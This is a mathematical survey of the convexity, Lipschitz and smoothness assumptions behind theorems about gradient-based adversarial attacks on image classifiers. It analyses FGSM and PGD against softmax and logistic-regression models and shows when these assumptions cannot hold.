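# Lipschitz and Convexity Assumptions in the Theory of Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks, and Whether Real Classifiers Meet Them

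## What does a gradient-based attack do, and what does its theory need to know about the classifier?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. For example, a network might label a photograph a wombat when a person still sees a panda. Many methods for finding such inputs use the gradient, which measures how one of the classifier's scores responds to a small change in each pixel. They then shift the pixels in the direction that changes the score fastest. These gradient-based attacks are still the most widely studied attacks on classifiers, according to *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026).

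A theorem that a gradient-based attack will succeed, or will need at most a certain number of steps, must assume something about the shape of the function that the attack climbs or descends. Common assumptions are that the function is convex or concave, meaning roughly that it bends only one way, and that its value or its gradient changes at a bounded rate (a Lipschitz condition). The design of an ordinary neural network does not guarantee that it bends only one way, so it is unclear how well such theorems apply to the classifiers people use.

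### The classifier and the attacker's goal

A classifier with $K$ classes takes an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers such as pixel intensities between 0 and 1, and computes $K$ raw scores $z_1(x),\dots,z_K(x)$, the logits. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j(x)}}.$$

The classifier predicts the most probable class, which is also the class with the largest logit. The class-probability function of class $k$ maps $x$ to $p_k(x)$.

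Suppose the classifier correctly assigns $x$ to its true class $y$. An adversarial example is a valid input $x'$ that the classifier assigns to a different class and that satisfies $\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The meaning of this budget depends on the norm. Under the $L_\infty$ norm, each pixel can change by up to $\varepsilon$, and under the $L_2$ norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change can be at most $\varepsilon$. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) also requires that a ground-truth classifier, which stands in for human judgement, give $x'$ the same label as $x$. Attack papers mostly take this condition for granted.

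An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a chosen wrong class $t$. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) therefore targets the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, which produces mistakes such as classifying a dog as an airplane.

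A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, so correctness has no useful gradient. The attacker instead uses a score that varies gradually. This is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of a class's probability, because classifiers normally train on it too. The table lists the common scores, and its last column gives the shape under which every local optimum of the attacker's problem is the best point in the whole budget.

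| Attack | Score | The attack | Favourable shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | true-class probability $p_y(x)$ | lowers it | convex |
| Untargeted | cross-entropy $-\log p_y(x)$ | raises it | concave |
| Untargeted | logit difference $\max_{i\ne y}z_i(x)-z_y(x)$ | raises it | concave |
| Targeted | target-class probability $p_t(x)$ | raises it | concave |
| Targeted | cross-entropy $-\log p_t(x)$ | lowers it | convex |
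| Targeted | logit difference $\max_{i\ne t}z_i(x)-z_t(x)$ | lowers it | convex |

Lowering $p_y$ and raising $-\log p_y$ are the same goal, and the two gradients lie along the same line, since $\nabla(-\log p_y)=-\nabla p_y/p_y$. The curvatures differ, though:

$$\nabla^2(-\log p_y)=-\frac{\nabla^2p_y}{p_y}+\frac{\nabla p_y\,\nabla p_y^{\top}}{p_y^{2}}.$$

The last term can only add upward curvature, so a concave cross-entropy implies a convex $p_y$, but the converse fails. For a targeted attack, the condition on the probability is the stronger one, because a concave $p_t$ implies a convex $-\log p_t$ but not the reverse. A theorem about one score therefore doesn't carry over to another just because both attacks have the same goal.

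Nor do the classifier's decisions settle what the score looks like. Multiply all the logits by ten and every answer stays the same, while the probabilities become much more extreme. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the gradient of cross-entropy as

$$\nabla_x(-\log p_y)=(p_y-1)\nabla_xz_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\nabla_xz_i,$$

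and every coefficient in it goes to zero as $p_y$ approaches 1. They took a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, whose gradient came out as exactly zero in almost every coordinate. Dividing its logits by a constant was enough to make a previously useless attack informative. An assumption about the slope or curvature of $p_k$ thus concerns that function at that scale, and two classifiers with identical decisions can differ on it.

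### One step and many steps

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Write $J(x,y)=-\log p_y(x)$ for the cross-entropy and replace it by its tangent at $x$, so that $J(x+\delta,y)\approx J(x,y)+\langle\nabla_xJ(x,y),\delta\rangle$. If each coordinate of $\delta$ may be at most $\varepsilon$ in size, the inner product is largest when every coordinate uses its full allowance with the sign of the matching gradient entry:

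$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_xJ(x,y)\big).$$

Under the tangent approximation, the loss then rises by $\varepsilon\lVert\nabla_xJ\rVert_1$. If the gradient's entries have average absolute value $m$, this rise equals $\varepsilon md$, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. The targeted version lowers the cross-entropy for the target class $t$, so it subtracts the step: $x'=x-\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_xJ(x,t))$.

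For logistic regression, the two-class model whose logit is an affine function $w^\top x+b$, the FGSM step is exactly the worst perturbation in the $L_\infty$ budget. For a given label, the gradient of the loss changes length but always points in the same direction, so the best direction at the starting point remains the best everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to separate handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack with $\varepsilon=0.25$ raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

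A deep network's gradient does turn as the input moves, which is a reason to take smaller steps and look again. Kurakin and colleagues repeated the sign step and clipped each pixel back into the allowed range after every move. This is a form of projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack:

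$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi_S\Big(x^{(k)}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_xJ(x^{(k)},y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $S$ is the set of valid inputs within the budget, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_S$ moves a point to the nearest point of $S$. The attack starts at $x$ or at a random point of $S$. Strictly, this is gradient ascent, since it raises the cross-entropy. The targeted version replaces $y$ with $t$ and subtracts the step. Using another score from the table changes only the function whose gradient is taken. For an $L_2$ budget, the attack steps along the gradient itself, usually rescaled to a fixed length, instead of taking its sign as the $L_\infty$ version does.

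The textbook algorithm adds a multiple of the raw gradient, $x^{(k)}+\eta\nabla f(x^{(k)})$, and then projects. Replacing the gradient with its sign gives a different algorithm, and a convergence proof for the raw-gradient version doesn't automatically cover it.

### Convex, Lipschitz, smooth

The definitions below concern a function $f$ of the input on a region $S$ that contains the line segment between any two of its points, as a norm ball or a box does. Whether each assumption holds depends on $S$, because a function can be convex on a small ball around an image but not on a larger one.

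The function is convex on $S$ if, for all $u,v$ in $S$ and all $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

$$f(\lambda u+(1-\lambda)v)\le\lambda f(u)+(1-\lambda)f(v).$$

The graph of a convex function lies on or below its chords, so a straight line is convex. If $f$ is differentiable, an equivalent condition is that the graph lies on or above every tangent, $f(v)\ge f(u)+\langle\nabla f(u),v-u\rangle$. If $f$ is twice differentiable, another equivalent condition is that the input Hessian, the matrix $\nabla^2f$ of second derivatives with respect to $x$, satisfies $\nabla^2f\succeq0$ everywhere, meaning that $f$ curves downwards in no direction. A function is concave if its negative is convex. Its graph lies on or above its chords and, if the function is differentiable, on or below its tangents. If it is twice differentiable, $\nabla^2f\preceq0$.

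Strong convexity with constant $\mu>0$ rules out flat stretches:

$$f(v)\ge f(u)+\langle\nabla f(u),v-u\rangle+\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert v-u\rVert_2^2.$$

A function $f$ is $\mu$-strongly convex if, at each point, a paraboloid of curvature $\mu$ fits under its graph and touches it there. When $f$ is twice differentiable, this means $\nabla^2f\succeq\mu I$, so $f$ curves upwards by at least $\mu$ in every direction, including directions in pixel space that have nothing to do with the class.

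The function $f$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if $|f(u)-f(v)|\le L\lVert u-v\rVert$ for all $u$ and $v$. Its one-dimensional graph is never steeper than $L$, so the graph stays inside a double wedge, with edges of slope $L$ and $-L$, centered at any of its points. This bounds the gradient but does not directly limit the Hessian. The constant again depends on the norm. When distances are measured in $L_\infty$, it bounds the gradient's $L_1$ norm, which can be up to $\sqrt d$ times the Euclidean norm, or about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image with its 3,072 numbers.

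Smoothness with constant $\beta$ is a Lipschitz condition on the gradient:

$$\lVert\nabla f(u)-\nabla f(v)\rVert_2\le\beta\lVert u-v\rVert_2.$$

The picture is a graph held between two parabolas that touch it at the chosen point, one opening upwards and one downwards, and the Hessian form is $-\beta I\preceq\nabla^2f\preceq\beta I$. Schmidt, in *Convex Optimization Cheat Sheet*, lists only the upper half, because there $f$ is already convex and the lower half comes for free. A class-probability function has no such head start and needs both halves. (Many texts, Petersen and Zech's included, write $L$ for this constant too.)

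A function can be Lipschitz and smooth without being convex or concave. One example is the logistic curve $1/(1+e^{-s})$, which gives a two-class softmax probability as a function of the logit difference $s$. Its slope never exceeds $1/4$ and its second derivative stays below 0.1 in absolute value, so it is Lipschitz and smooth. But it is convex for $s<0$ and concave for $s>0$, so it is neither over the whole line.

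### From a point to a finite step

Kurakin and colleagues point out that none of their methods guarantees a misclassification. The trouble lies in what a gradient is. It describes the function at one point, and for a step $\delta$

$$f(x+\delta)=f(x)+\langle\nabla f(x),\delta\rangle+\text{remainder},$$

where the remainder shrinks like $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ for a twice-differentiable $f$ as the step shrinks to nothing. An attack's step does not shrink to nothing. With the $L_\infty$ budget of 0.031 that Croce and Hein used on CIFAR-10, a full FGSM step can have a Euclidean length of about 1.7.

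The gradient can change greatly between an image and an adversarial example. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) examine an attack objective whose gradient, they argue, follows that of the target-class probability. Its average gradient was $2^{-20}$, about a millionth, around the original image and one half at the closest adversarial example. There is similar evidence for networks built from ReLU units, which output $\max(0,s)$ and so make the logits exactly affine on each of many small regions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that images and their FGSM versions lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one.

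Each property above replaces the unknown remainder with an inequality. Smoothness bounds its size by $\frac{\beta}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2$. For an FGSM step on a smooth cross-entropy with gradient $g$ this gives

$$J(x+\delta,y)\ge J(x,y)+\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_1-\frac{\beta}{2}d\varepsilon^2,$$

so the attack provably raises the loss whenever $\varepsilon<2\lVert g\rVert_1/(\beta d)$. Past that point the step may still work, but the bound no longer shows it.

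Convexity and concavity fix the sign of the remainder for steps of any length. If the cross-entropy is convex, it never falls below its tangent, so FGSM gains at least $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_1$. FGSM may still miss the best perturbation, and so may an attack that takes many small steps. For example, small uphill steps on $f(s)=s^2$ over the interval from $-1$ to $2$, starting at $s=-0.1$, end at $-1$, where $f$ is 1, and miss the value 4 at $s=2$. If the cross-entropy is concave, it never rises above its tangent, so no perturbation in the $L_\infty$ budget gains more than $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_1$, which is a useful bound for a defender. Concavity also helps the attacker, because every local maximum is then a global one.

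Using a Lipschitz bound does not require a gradient. If $p_y(x)=0.9$ and $p_y$ has Lipschitz constant $L=2$, any perturbation smaller than 0.2 leaves the true class with more than half the probability, so the predicted label does not change.

Theorems about repeated steps need more than convexity. Croce and Hein note that a fixed step size does not guarantee convergence even on convex problems. Assuming both smoothness, which is a Lipschitz condition on the gradient, and strong convexity is attractive because the first gives a safe step size and the second gives faster convergence. For an unconstrained function that is $\beta$-smooth and $\mu$-strongly convex, Petersen and Zech prove that gradient descent with step size $1/\beta$ multiplies the bound on the squared distance to the minimum by $1-\mu/\beta$ at each step. With $\mu/\beta=0.1$, at most about half a percent of the starting squared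 distance remains after fifty steps.

### Convex in what?

A classifier's loss depends on two things, the input $x$ and the weights $\theta$ that training has set. Training changes $\theta$ and holds the data fixed; an attack holds $\theta$ fixed and changes $x$. Mądry and colleagues combine the two in the problem of training a network that resists attack:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\,J(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big],$$

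with $\delta$ restricted to the budget. They describe the outer problem as non-convex and the inner one, the attack, as non-concave.

A loss can be convex in the weights $\theta$ without being convex in the input $x$. For example, if a model predicts $\theta\sin x$, its squared loss is convex in $\theta$ for every $x$ but not convex in $x$ for any non-zero $\theta$. Deep learning textbooks usually state the definitions above with the weights as the variable, as Petersen and Zech do, because their subject is training. The inequalities are the same, but the Hessian is a different matrix, with one row per weight instead of one per pixel. In *How to beat a Bayesian adversary*, Ding, Jin and colleagues (2024) assume strong convexity in the parameters to prove that a robust training method converges, though they call that assumption unrealistic for deep learning. Theorems about the attack need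 the corresponding property in $x$, which does not follow from convexity in the weights.

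## What does strong Lipschitz-convexity of a class-probability function assume?

"Strong Lipschitz-convexity" has no standard definition. The phrase combines strong convexity with a Lipschitz bound, but it doesn't specify whether the bound applies to the function's values or its gradient, or on which inputs the two conditions must hold. Depending on these choices, the assumption can be usable in a small neighbourhood of an image or impossible for any class-probability function to satisfy.

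### Values, gradients and regions

Write $p$ for the class-probability function of one class and $S$ for the region on which the assumption holds. The definition in Mathlib's *Uniformly and strongly convex functions*, part of a library of computer-checked mathematics, makes both the set and the constant explicit. In the present notation, $p$ is $\mu$-strongly convex on $S$ if, for all $u,v$ in $S$ and all $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

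$$p(\lambda u+(1-\lambda)v)\le\lambda p(u)+(1-\lambda)p(v)-\frac{\mu}{2}\lambda(1-\lambda)\lVert u-v\rVert_2^2.$$

This strengthens the ordinary chord inequality by requiring the graph to lie below the chord by at least a given amount, which at the midpoint is $\frac{\mu}{8}\lVert u-v\rVert_2^2$. For differentiable functions, the condition is equivalent to the tangent version given earlier. The chord version is convenient because it involves only values of $p$, which must lie between 0 and 1.

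Attack theory uses two versions of the Lipschitz assumption: Lipschitz values, which limit the slope of $p$ to $L$, and a Lipschitz gradient, which limits its curvature to $\beta$. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) assumes that the difference between two class scores has Lipschitz values near an image, and derives a distance within which no attack can change the label. The constant in such results is the largest gradient norm over the region, as the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) instead assumes a Lipschitz gradient on the set of inputs that a two-class classifier labels positive. If the function is twice differentiable there, the gradient's Lipschitz constant is the largest absolute curvature in any direction.

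The two meanings are easy to confuse. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (2024) defines "$L$-Lipschitz" as a bound on how fast a function's values change. It then quotes a lemma that gradient descent with step size $1/L$ converges if the function is $L$-Lipschitz and its squared gradient norm is at least $\mu$ times its value. That step size is safe when the *gradient* is $L$-Lipschitz, but it can fail when only the values are. For example, $f(s)=|s|$ on $[-1,1]$ has $L=1$ and meets the other condition with $\mu=1$ wherever it has a gradient, but a step of size 1 from $s=0.3$ lands on $-0.7$, where $f$ is larger.

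As for the region, there are three natural candidates:

- All of $\mathbb{R}^d$. A network's formula usually gives an output for any list of $d$ numbers, including lists that are not images.
- The box $[0,1]^d$ of valid images.
- A small ball around one image, perhaps no larger than the perturbation budget.

An assumption about a smaller region is weaker, and a theorem about an attack that never leaves its budget only needs the assumption to hold within that budget. Some results need even less. For instance, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) relies on a bound on how much the gradient changes within one small ball, and does not require convexity.

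Adversarial-training theory contains something close to the full compound. Part of the analysis in *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) takes the loss to be strongly concave in a norm ball around each example, alongside Lipschitz conditions on its gradients. This says something about the true-class probability too. If the cross-entropy $J=-\log p_y$ satisfies $\nabla^2J\preceq-\mu I$, rearranging the formula that links the two Hessians gives

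$$\nabla^2p_y\succeq\mu\,p_y\,I+\frac{\nabla p_y\nabla p_y^\top}{p_y}.$$

So $p_y$ is strongly convex in that ball, with a constant of at least $\mu$ times its smallest value there.

No theorem about attacks appears to be called "strong Lipschitz-convexity", and some attacks that use gradients to increase a class probability are stated without a curvature condition. One example is *AdvDiff* (Dai, Liang and Xiao, 2023), which uses a diffusion model, a system that generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. After each step, the attack shifts the image along the gradient of $\log p_t$, the log-probability of the target class. To derive the size of the shift, Dai and colleagues replace $\log p_t$ with its tangent and combine it with the Gaussian distribution of the next step, but they don't bound the error that the tangent introduces.

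A Lipschitz gradient would give such a bound. If $\log p_t$ is $\beta$-smooth, the tangent is off by at most $\frac{\beta}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2$ for a step $\delta$. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ coordinates has squared length of about $d\sigma^2$, so the error is at most about $\beta d\sigma^2/2$. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) presents a later method that steers images towards the overlap between the true and target classes. The theorems in its appendix describe the diffusion process and assume nothing about the classifier's curvature.

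### The two-sided bound

The version with the most consequences combines strong convexity with a Lipschitz gradient. Let $g=\nabla p(x)$, and suppose that $x$ and $x+\delta$ both lie in $S$. Then

$$p(x)+\langle g,\delta\rangle+\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2\ \le\ p(x+\delta)\ \le\ p(x)+\langle g,\delta\rangle+\frac{\beta}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2.$$

The left half is the tangent form of strong convexity. For the right half, add up the slope along the segment from $x$ to $x+\delta$. After a fraction $\tau$ of the way, the gradient has changed by at most $\beta\tau\lVert\delta\rVert_2$, so

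$$p(x+\delta)-p(x)-\langle g,\delta\rangle=\int_0^1\langle\nabla p(x+\tau\delta)-g,\delta\rangle\,d\tau\le\int_0^1\beta\tau\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2\,d\tau=\frac{\beta}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2.$$

The graph of $p$ therefore lies between two upward-opening paraboloids that touch it at $x$. If $p$ itself, rather than its gradient, is assumed to be Lipschitz, the upper bound becomes the cone $p(x)+L\lVert\delta\rVert_2$.

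Suppose an attack wants to *raise* $p$, as a targeted attack does with the target-class probability. A step of length $s$ along the gradient gains at least $s\lVert g\rVert_2+\frac{\mu}{2}s^2$. If $p(x)=0.02$ and $\lVert g\rVert_2=0.3$, a step of length 0.5 brings the probability to at least 0.17 even with $\mu=0$. The slope in the direction of the step also grows by at least $\mu s$, so the next gradient is at least that much longer. It follows that $n$ such steps gain at least

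$$ns\lVert g\rVert_2+\frac{\mu}{2}(ns)^2,$$

provided that they stay inside $S$ and need no projection. A single straight step of length $ns$ has the same guarantee, so the attack loses none of it by bending its path.

Gradient ascent can make progress without convexity. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses a lemma showing that continuous-time gradient ascent never lowers a locally Lipschitz margin, under a technical condition that ReLU networks meet. Convexity adds a lower bound on the gain, but it doesn't guarantee reaching the highest point within the perturbation budget.

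A defender can use the same lower bound. *Asymmetric certified robustness via feature-convex neural networks* (Pfrommer, 2023) describes a classifier whose score is a convex function of some features of the input. The score never drops below its tangent plane, so a small change to the features can lower it only by a limited amount, and the label provably stays the same within some region.

Now suppose the goal is to *lower* $p$, as in an untargeted attack, where $p$ is the true-class probability. Suppose also that the attack has stopped at $u$, but $p$ is smaller at another point $v$ in the budget. The chord from $u$ to $v$ slopes downwards, and the graph lies on or below it, so $p$ falls as soon as the attack moves from $u$ towards $v$. Hence $u$ is not a local minimum, and every local minimum within the budget is global. By the upper bound, a step of $-g/\beta$ lowers $p$ by at least $\lVert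 g\rVert_2^2/(2\beta)$, if the new point is still in the region.

Strong convexity also tells the attacker when to give up. Minimizing the lower bound over all $\delta$ gives

$$p(x)-\min_Sp\le\frac{\lVert g\rVert_2^2}{2\mu},$$

so a short enough gradient means that little further reduction is possible. Of course, the minimum may still leave the true class as the most probable one. Convexity makes the lowest point easier to find, but it doesn't make that point an adversarial example.

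### What the range from 0 to 1 rules out

Nothing so far has used the fact that $p$ is a probability. Once that comes in, the version on all of $\mathbb{R}^d$ collapses. Suppose a convex $p$ takes two different values, $p(u)<p(v)$, and continue along the line from $u$ through $v$ until the distance from $u$ is $m$ times the distance between them. For $m\ge1$, convexity requires

$$p(u+m(v-u))\ge p(u)+m\big(p(v)-p(u)\big).$$

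The right-hand side eventually exceeds 1. For example, if $p(u)=0.5$ and $p(v)=0.6$, it does so once $m$ passes 5. The only convex class-probability functions on the whole space are therefore constant, and a constant function is not strongly convex.

A strongly convex function can't have Lipschitz values on the whole space, even if it isn't a probability. Adding the tangent inequalities at $u$ and $v$ shows that their gradients differ by at least $\mu\lVert u-v\rVert_2$. If the function's values are $L$-Lipschitz, neither gradient is longer than $L$, so the two differ by at most $2L$. Therefore, no two points of a region where both assumptions hold can be more than $2L/\mu$ apart. For example, $s^2$ is strongly convex, but Nguyen and Khanh (2019), in *Lipschitz Continuity of Convex Functions*, point out that it isn't Lipschitz on the half-line from 0 to infinity. Its gradient is Lipschitz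 there, so strong convexity and a Lipschitz gradient can hold together on an unbounded region, but not for a function confined between 0 and 1.

On a bounded region, convexity and the 0-to-1 range already imply most of what "Lipschitz values" would add. Suppose the ball of radius $\rho$ around $x$ lies inside $S$. Moving a distance $\rho$ along the gradient raises $p$ by at least $\rho\lVert g\rVert_2$, and $p$ cannot pass 1, so

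$$\lVert\nabla p(x)\rVert_2\le\frac{1-p(x)}{\rho}.$$

This bound becomes useless near the edge of the region. Nguyen and Khanh note that convex functions in general are locally Lipschitz at interior points of their domain, but not necessarily at boundary points. For example, $1-\sqrt s$ on $[0,1]$ stays between 0 and 1 and is strongly convex with $\mu=1/4$, yet its slope is infinite at $s=0$. The explicit Lipschitz assumption matters mainly at such edges, or when a theorem requires a smaller $L$ than the range provides.

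### Probabilities that sum to one

A further restriction comes from looking at all the classes together. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) defines a classifier as a map into the unit simplex, the set of lists of $K$ non-negative numbers that add up to one. Each class probability is then determined by the others:

$$p_k=1-\sum_{j\ne k}p_j.$$

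Because the probabilities sum to 1, $p_k = 1 - \sum_{j \neq k} p_j$. If every $p_j$ is convex on $S$, the right-hand side is concave, so $p_k$ is both convex and concave, and therefore affine. The same argument applies to every class, so assuming that all the class-probability functions are convex means assuming that each is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant. They can't all be strongly convex on any region with more than one point.

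At most $K-1$ of the $K$ class-probability functions can be strongly convex at once. If $K-1$ of them are, each with constant $\mu$, the remaining one is strongly concave with constant at least $(K-1)\mu$.

With two classes, $p_2=1-p_1$, so $p_2$ is concave whenever $p_1$ is convex. An attack on an image of class 1 lowers $p_1$, which is equivalent to raising $p_2$, and the convexity of $p_1$ makes this easier. But an attack on an image of class 2 has to lower the concave function $p_2$, and it can get stuck in a local minimum. A convexity assumption can therefore suit attacks on both classes over the same region only if the probabilities are affine.

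### How small $\mu$ has to be

The image box is bounded, so a strongly convex probability can exist on it. The remaining issue is the size of $\mu$. Take two opposite corners of $[0,1]^d$, which are $\sqrt d$ apart, and apply the chord inequality at the centre $c$ of the box. The probability is at most 1 at each corner and at least 0 at the centre, so

$$0\le p(c)\le1-\frac{\mu d}{8},\qquad\text{hence}\qquad\mu\le\frac8d.$$

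The same calculation across a diameter of a Euclidean ball of radius $r$ gives $\mu\le2/r^2$. The range alone cannot give a tighter limit in either case. The lecture notes *Strong Convexity* state that the strong convexity constant of a quadratic function $\frac12x^\top Ax$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $A$. The function $\frac4d\lVert x-c\rVert_2^2$ therefore has $\mu=8/d$, and it rises from 0 at the centre of the box to 1 at the corners.

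A CIFAR-10 image has $d=3{,}072$, and a 224 × 224 colour image, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, has $d=150{,}528$. The table gives the largest possible $\mu$ and the most that the quadratic term $\frac\mu2\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2$ can add to the guaranteed gain from a step of length 0.5.

| Region | Largest $\mu$ | Guaranteed quadratic gain, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Box, $d=150{,}528$ | 0.000053 | 0.000007 |
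| Box, $d=3{,}072$ | 0.0026 | 0.0003 |
| Ball of radius 2 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Ball of radius 0.5 | 8 | 1 |

On the CIFAR-10 box, strong convexity can therefore add about 0.03 percentage points to what plain convexity guarantees for such a step. An $L_\infty$ attack can move further, because changing every pixel by $\varepsilon$ gives a step of squared length $d\varepsilon^2$. The dimension then cancels, and the quadratic gain is at most $4\varepsilon^2$, which is less than 0.004 (0.4 percentage points) for $\varepsilon=0.031$.

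The other uses of $\mu$ are weakened too. Consider an attacker with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 who wants to confirm that $p$ can fall by at most another 0.01. Any two points within the budget are at most 1 apart, so plain convexity guarantees this when the gradient's length is 0.01. The test that uses $\mu=0.0026$ is stricter, requiring a length of about 0.007, so strong convexity doesn't help here.

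The guaranteed convergence is also slow. If $\beta=1$, the factor $1-\mu/\beta$ for unconstrained gradient descent is 0.9974, and it takes nearly 1,800 steps to bring the bound on the squared distance down to 1% of its starting value. If all the classes but one share the same $\mu$, the concave class must also fit inside the range, which divides the limit on $\mu$ by another $K-1$. For ten classes on the CIFAR-10 box, the limit is then about 0.0003.

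So strong Lipschitz-convexity can be a useful assumption only if it is local. Within a ball of radius 0.5, a function can curve substantially while its values stay between 0 and 1. The bounds on probability therefore don't rule out the local assumption, but a trained classifier may still lack such curvature.

The location of the ball matters too. Suppose $p_y$ is $\mu$-strongly convex on a ball centred at the original image $x$, or just convex, with $\mu=0$. For any $\delta$ that stays in the ball, $x$ is the midpoint between $x+\delta$ and $x-\delta$. Since $p_y(x-\delta)$ is at most 1, the chord inequality gives

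$$p_y(x+\delta)\ge2p_y(x)-1+\mu\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2.$$

If the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.99 at the center of the ball, that probability is at least 0.98 throughout the ball. If the probability at the center is above 0.75, it stays above one half everywhere in the ball, so the ball contains no adversarial examples. Convexity should help an untargeted attack find the point where the true-class probability is lowest, but for an image classified this confidently, the classifier is still correct at that point. So if such an image has an adversarial example at distance $r$, its true-class probability is not convex on the ball of radius $r$ around it.

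Targeted attacks face a similar limit if the theorem assumes that the target-class probability $p_t$ is concave. Because $p_t(x-\delta)$ cannot be negative, concavity implies $p_t(x+\delta)\le2p_t(x)$, so a target-class probability of 0.001 can rise to at most 0.002. Assuming that the cross-entropy $-\log p_t$ is convex avoids this limit, because $-\log p_t$ has no upper bound.

Both arguments require the opposite point $x-\delta$ to be in the region. They may fail if the limits of the pixel range cut off part of the ball, because a pixel that is already black, for example, can only get brighter. If $x-\delta$ is in the region, a theorem that assumes $p_y$ is convex and still allows the attack to succeed must either start from a less confident prediction or apply on a ball nearer the decision boundary. In the second case, something else must explain how the attack reaches that ball.

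## Can a softmax neural classifier satisfy the assumption?

If a softmax classifier built from ReLU units has no more classes than its input has pixels, it cannot satisfy the strong convexity assumption, because none of its class-probability functions is strongly convex on any ball, however small. Plain convexity is possible in places, but with two classes the true-class probability is convex only where the classifier gets the image wrong. Smooth activations remove the obstacle to strong convexity, but they don't by themselves make a probability convex. These results follow from the formulas for softmax and the layers beneath it, without measuring a trained network.

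### Two classes

Logistic regression gives one class the probability $p=\sigma(w^\top x+b)$, where $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$ has derivative $\sigma(1-\sigma)$. By the chain rule $\nabla p=\sigma(1-\sigma)w$. Differentiating $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ brings in a factor of $1-2\sigma$, so

$$\nabla^2p=\sigma(1-\sigma)(1-2\sigma)\,ww^\top.$$

The curvature of $p$ along a unit direction $v$ is $\sigma(1-\sigma)(1-2\sigma)(w^\top v)^2$, so $p$ is convex where $p < 1/2$ and concave where $p > 1/2$. The curvature is zero if $v$ is orthogonal to $w$, because a step in that direction leaves the logit unchanged. An input with $d$ pixels has $d-1$ independent such directions, so $p$ is never strongly convex when $d > 1$.

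$p$ meets the Lipschitz conditions. The logistic curve's slope is at most $1/4$, so $p$ has Lipschitz constant $\lVert w\rVert_2/4$. *A max-affine spline approximation of neural networks using the Legendre transform* (Perrett, Wood and Brown, 2023) derives the extreme value of the curve's second derivative, $\sigma(1-\sigma)(1-2\sigma)$, which is $1/(6\sqrt3)$ or about 0.096 (the paper prints 0.96). The smoothness constant is therefore about $0.096\lVert w\rVert_2^2$ on the whole space.

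Suppose $\lVert w\rVert_2=10$ and the logit difference in favour of the target class is $-4$. The target probability is then about 0.018, and its gradient has length 0.177. The tangent approximation estimates that the attack needs a step of $(0.5-0.018)/0.177\approx2.73$ to raise the probability to one half. Adding the second-order term only lowers the estimate to 0.66. The true distance is the size of the logit difference divided by the length of the weight vector, $4/10=0.4$. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) shows that the same distance formula covers other budgets, with a different norm in the denominator.

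The size of the error depends on the score. All five rows below describe the same image and the same decision boundary.

| Score | Value at the image | Gradient length | Step the tangent predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target-class probability $p_t$ | 0.018 | 0.177 | 2.73 |
| True-class probability $p_y$ | 0.982 | 0.177 | 2.73 |
| Cross-entropy $-\log p_y$ | 0.018 | 0.180 | 3.75 |
| Cross-entropy $-\log p_t$ | 4.02 | 9.82 | 0.34 |
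| Logit difference | −4 | 10 | 0.40 |

Since $p_t$ is convex below one half, every step of an attack that raises it gains more than the tangent predicts. The slope grows from 0.177 at the image to 2.5 at the boundary. An attack that lowers $p_y$ from near one benefits equally, because $p_y=1-p_t$ is concave on this stretch and falls faster than its tangent. By the chord argument of the previous section, a convex $p_y$ could not drop below 0.964 on a ball centred at the image, but the actual $p_y$ reaches one half at a distance of 0.4.

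With two classes, the favourable shapes for the two attacks, a convex $p_y$ and a concave $p_t$, both occur on the side of the decision boundary where the image is already misclassified. Logistic regression is still easy to attack because its gradient points in the same direction everywhere.

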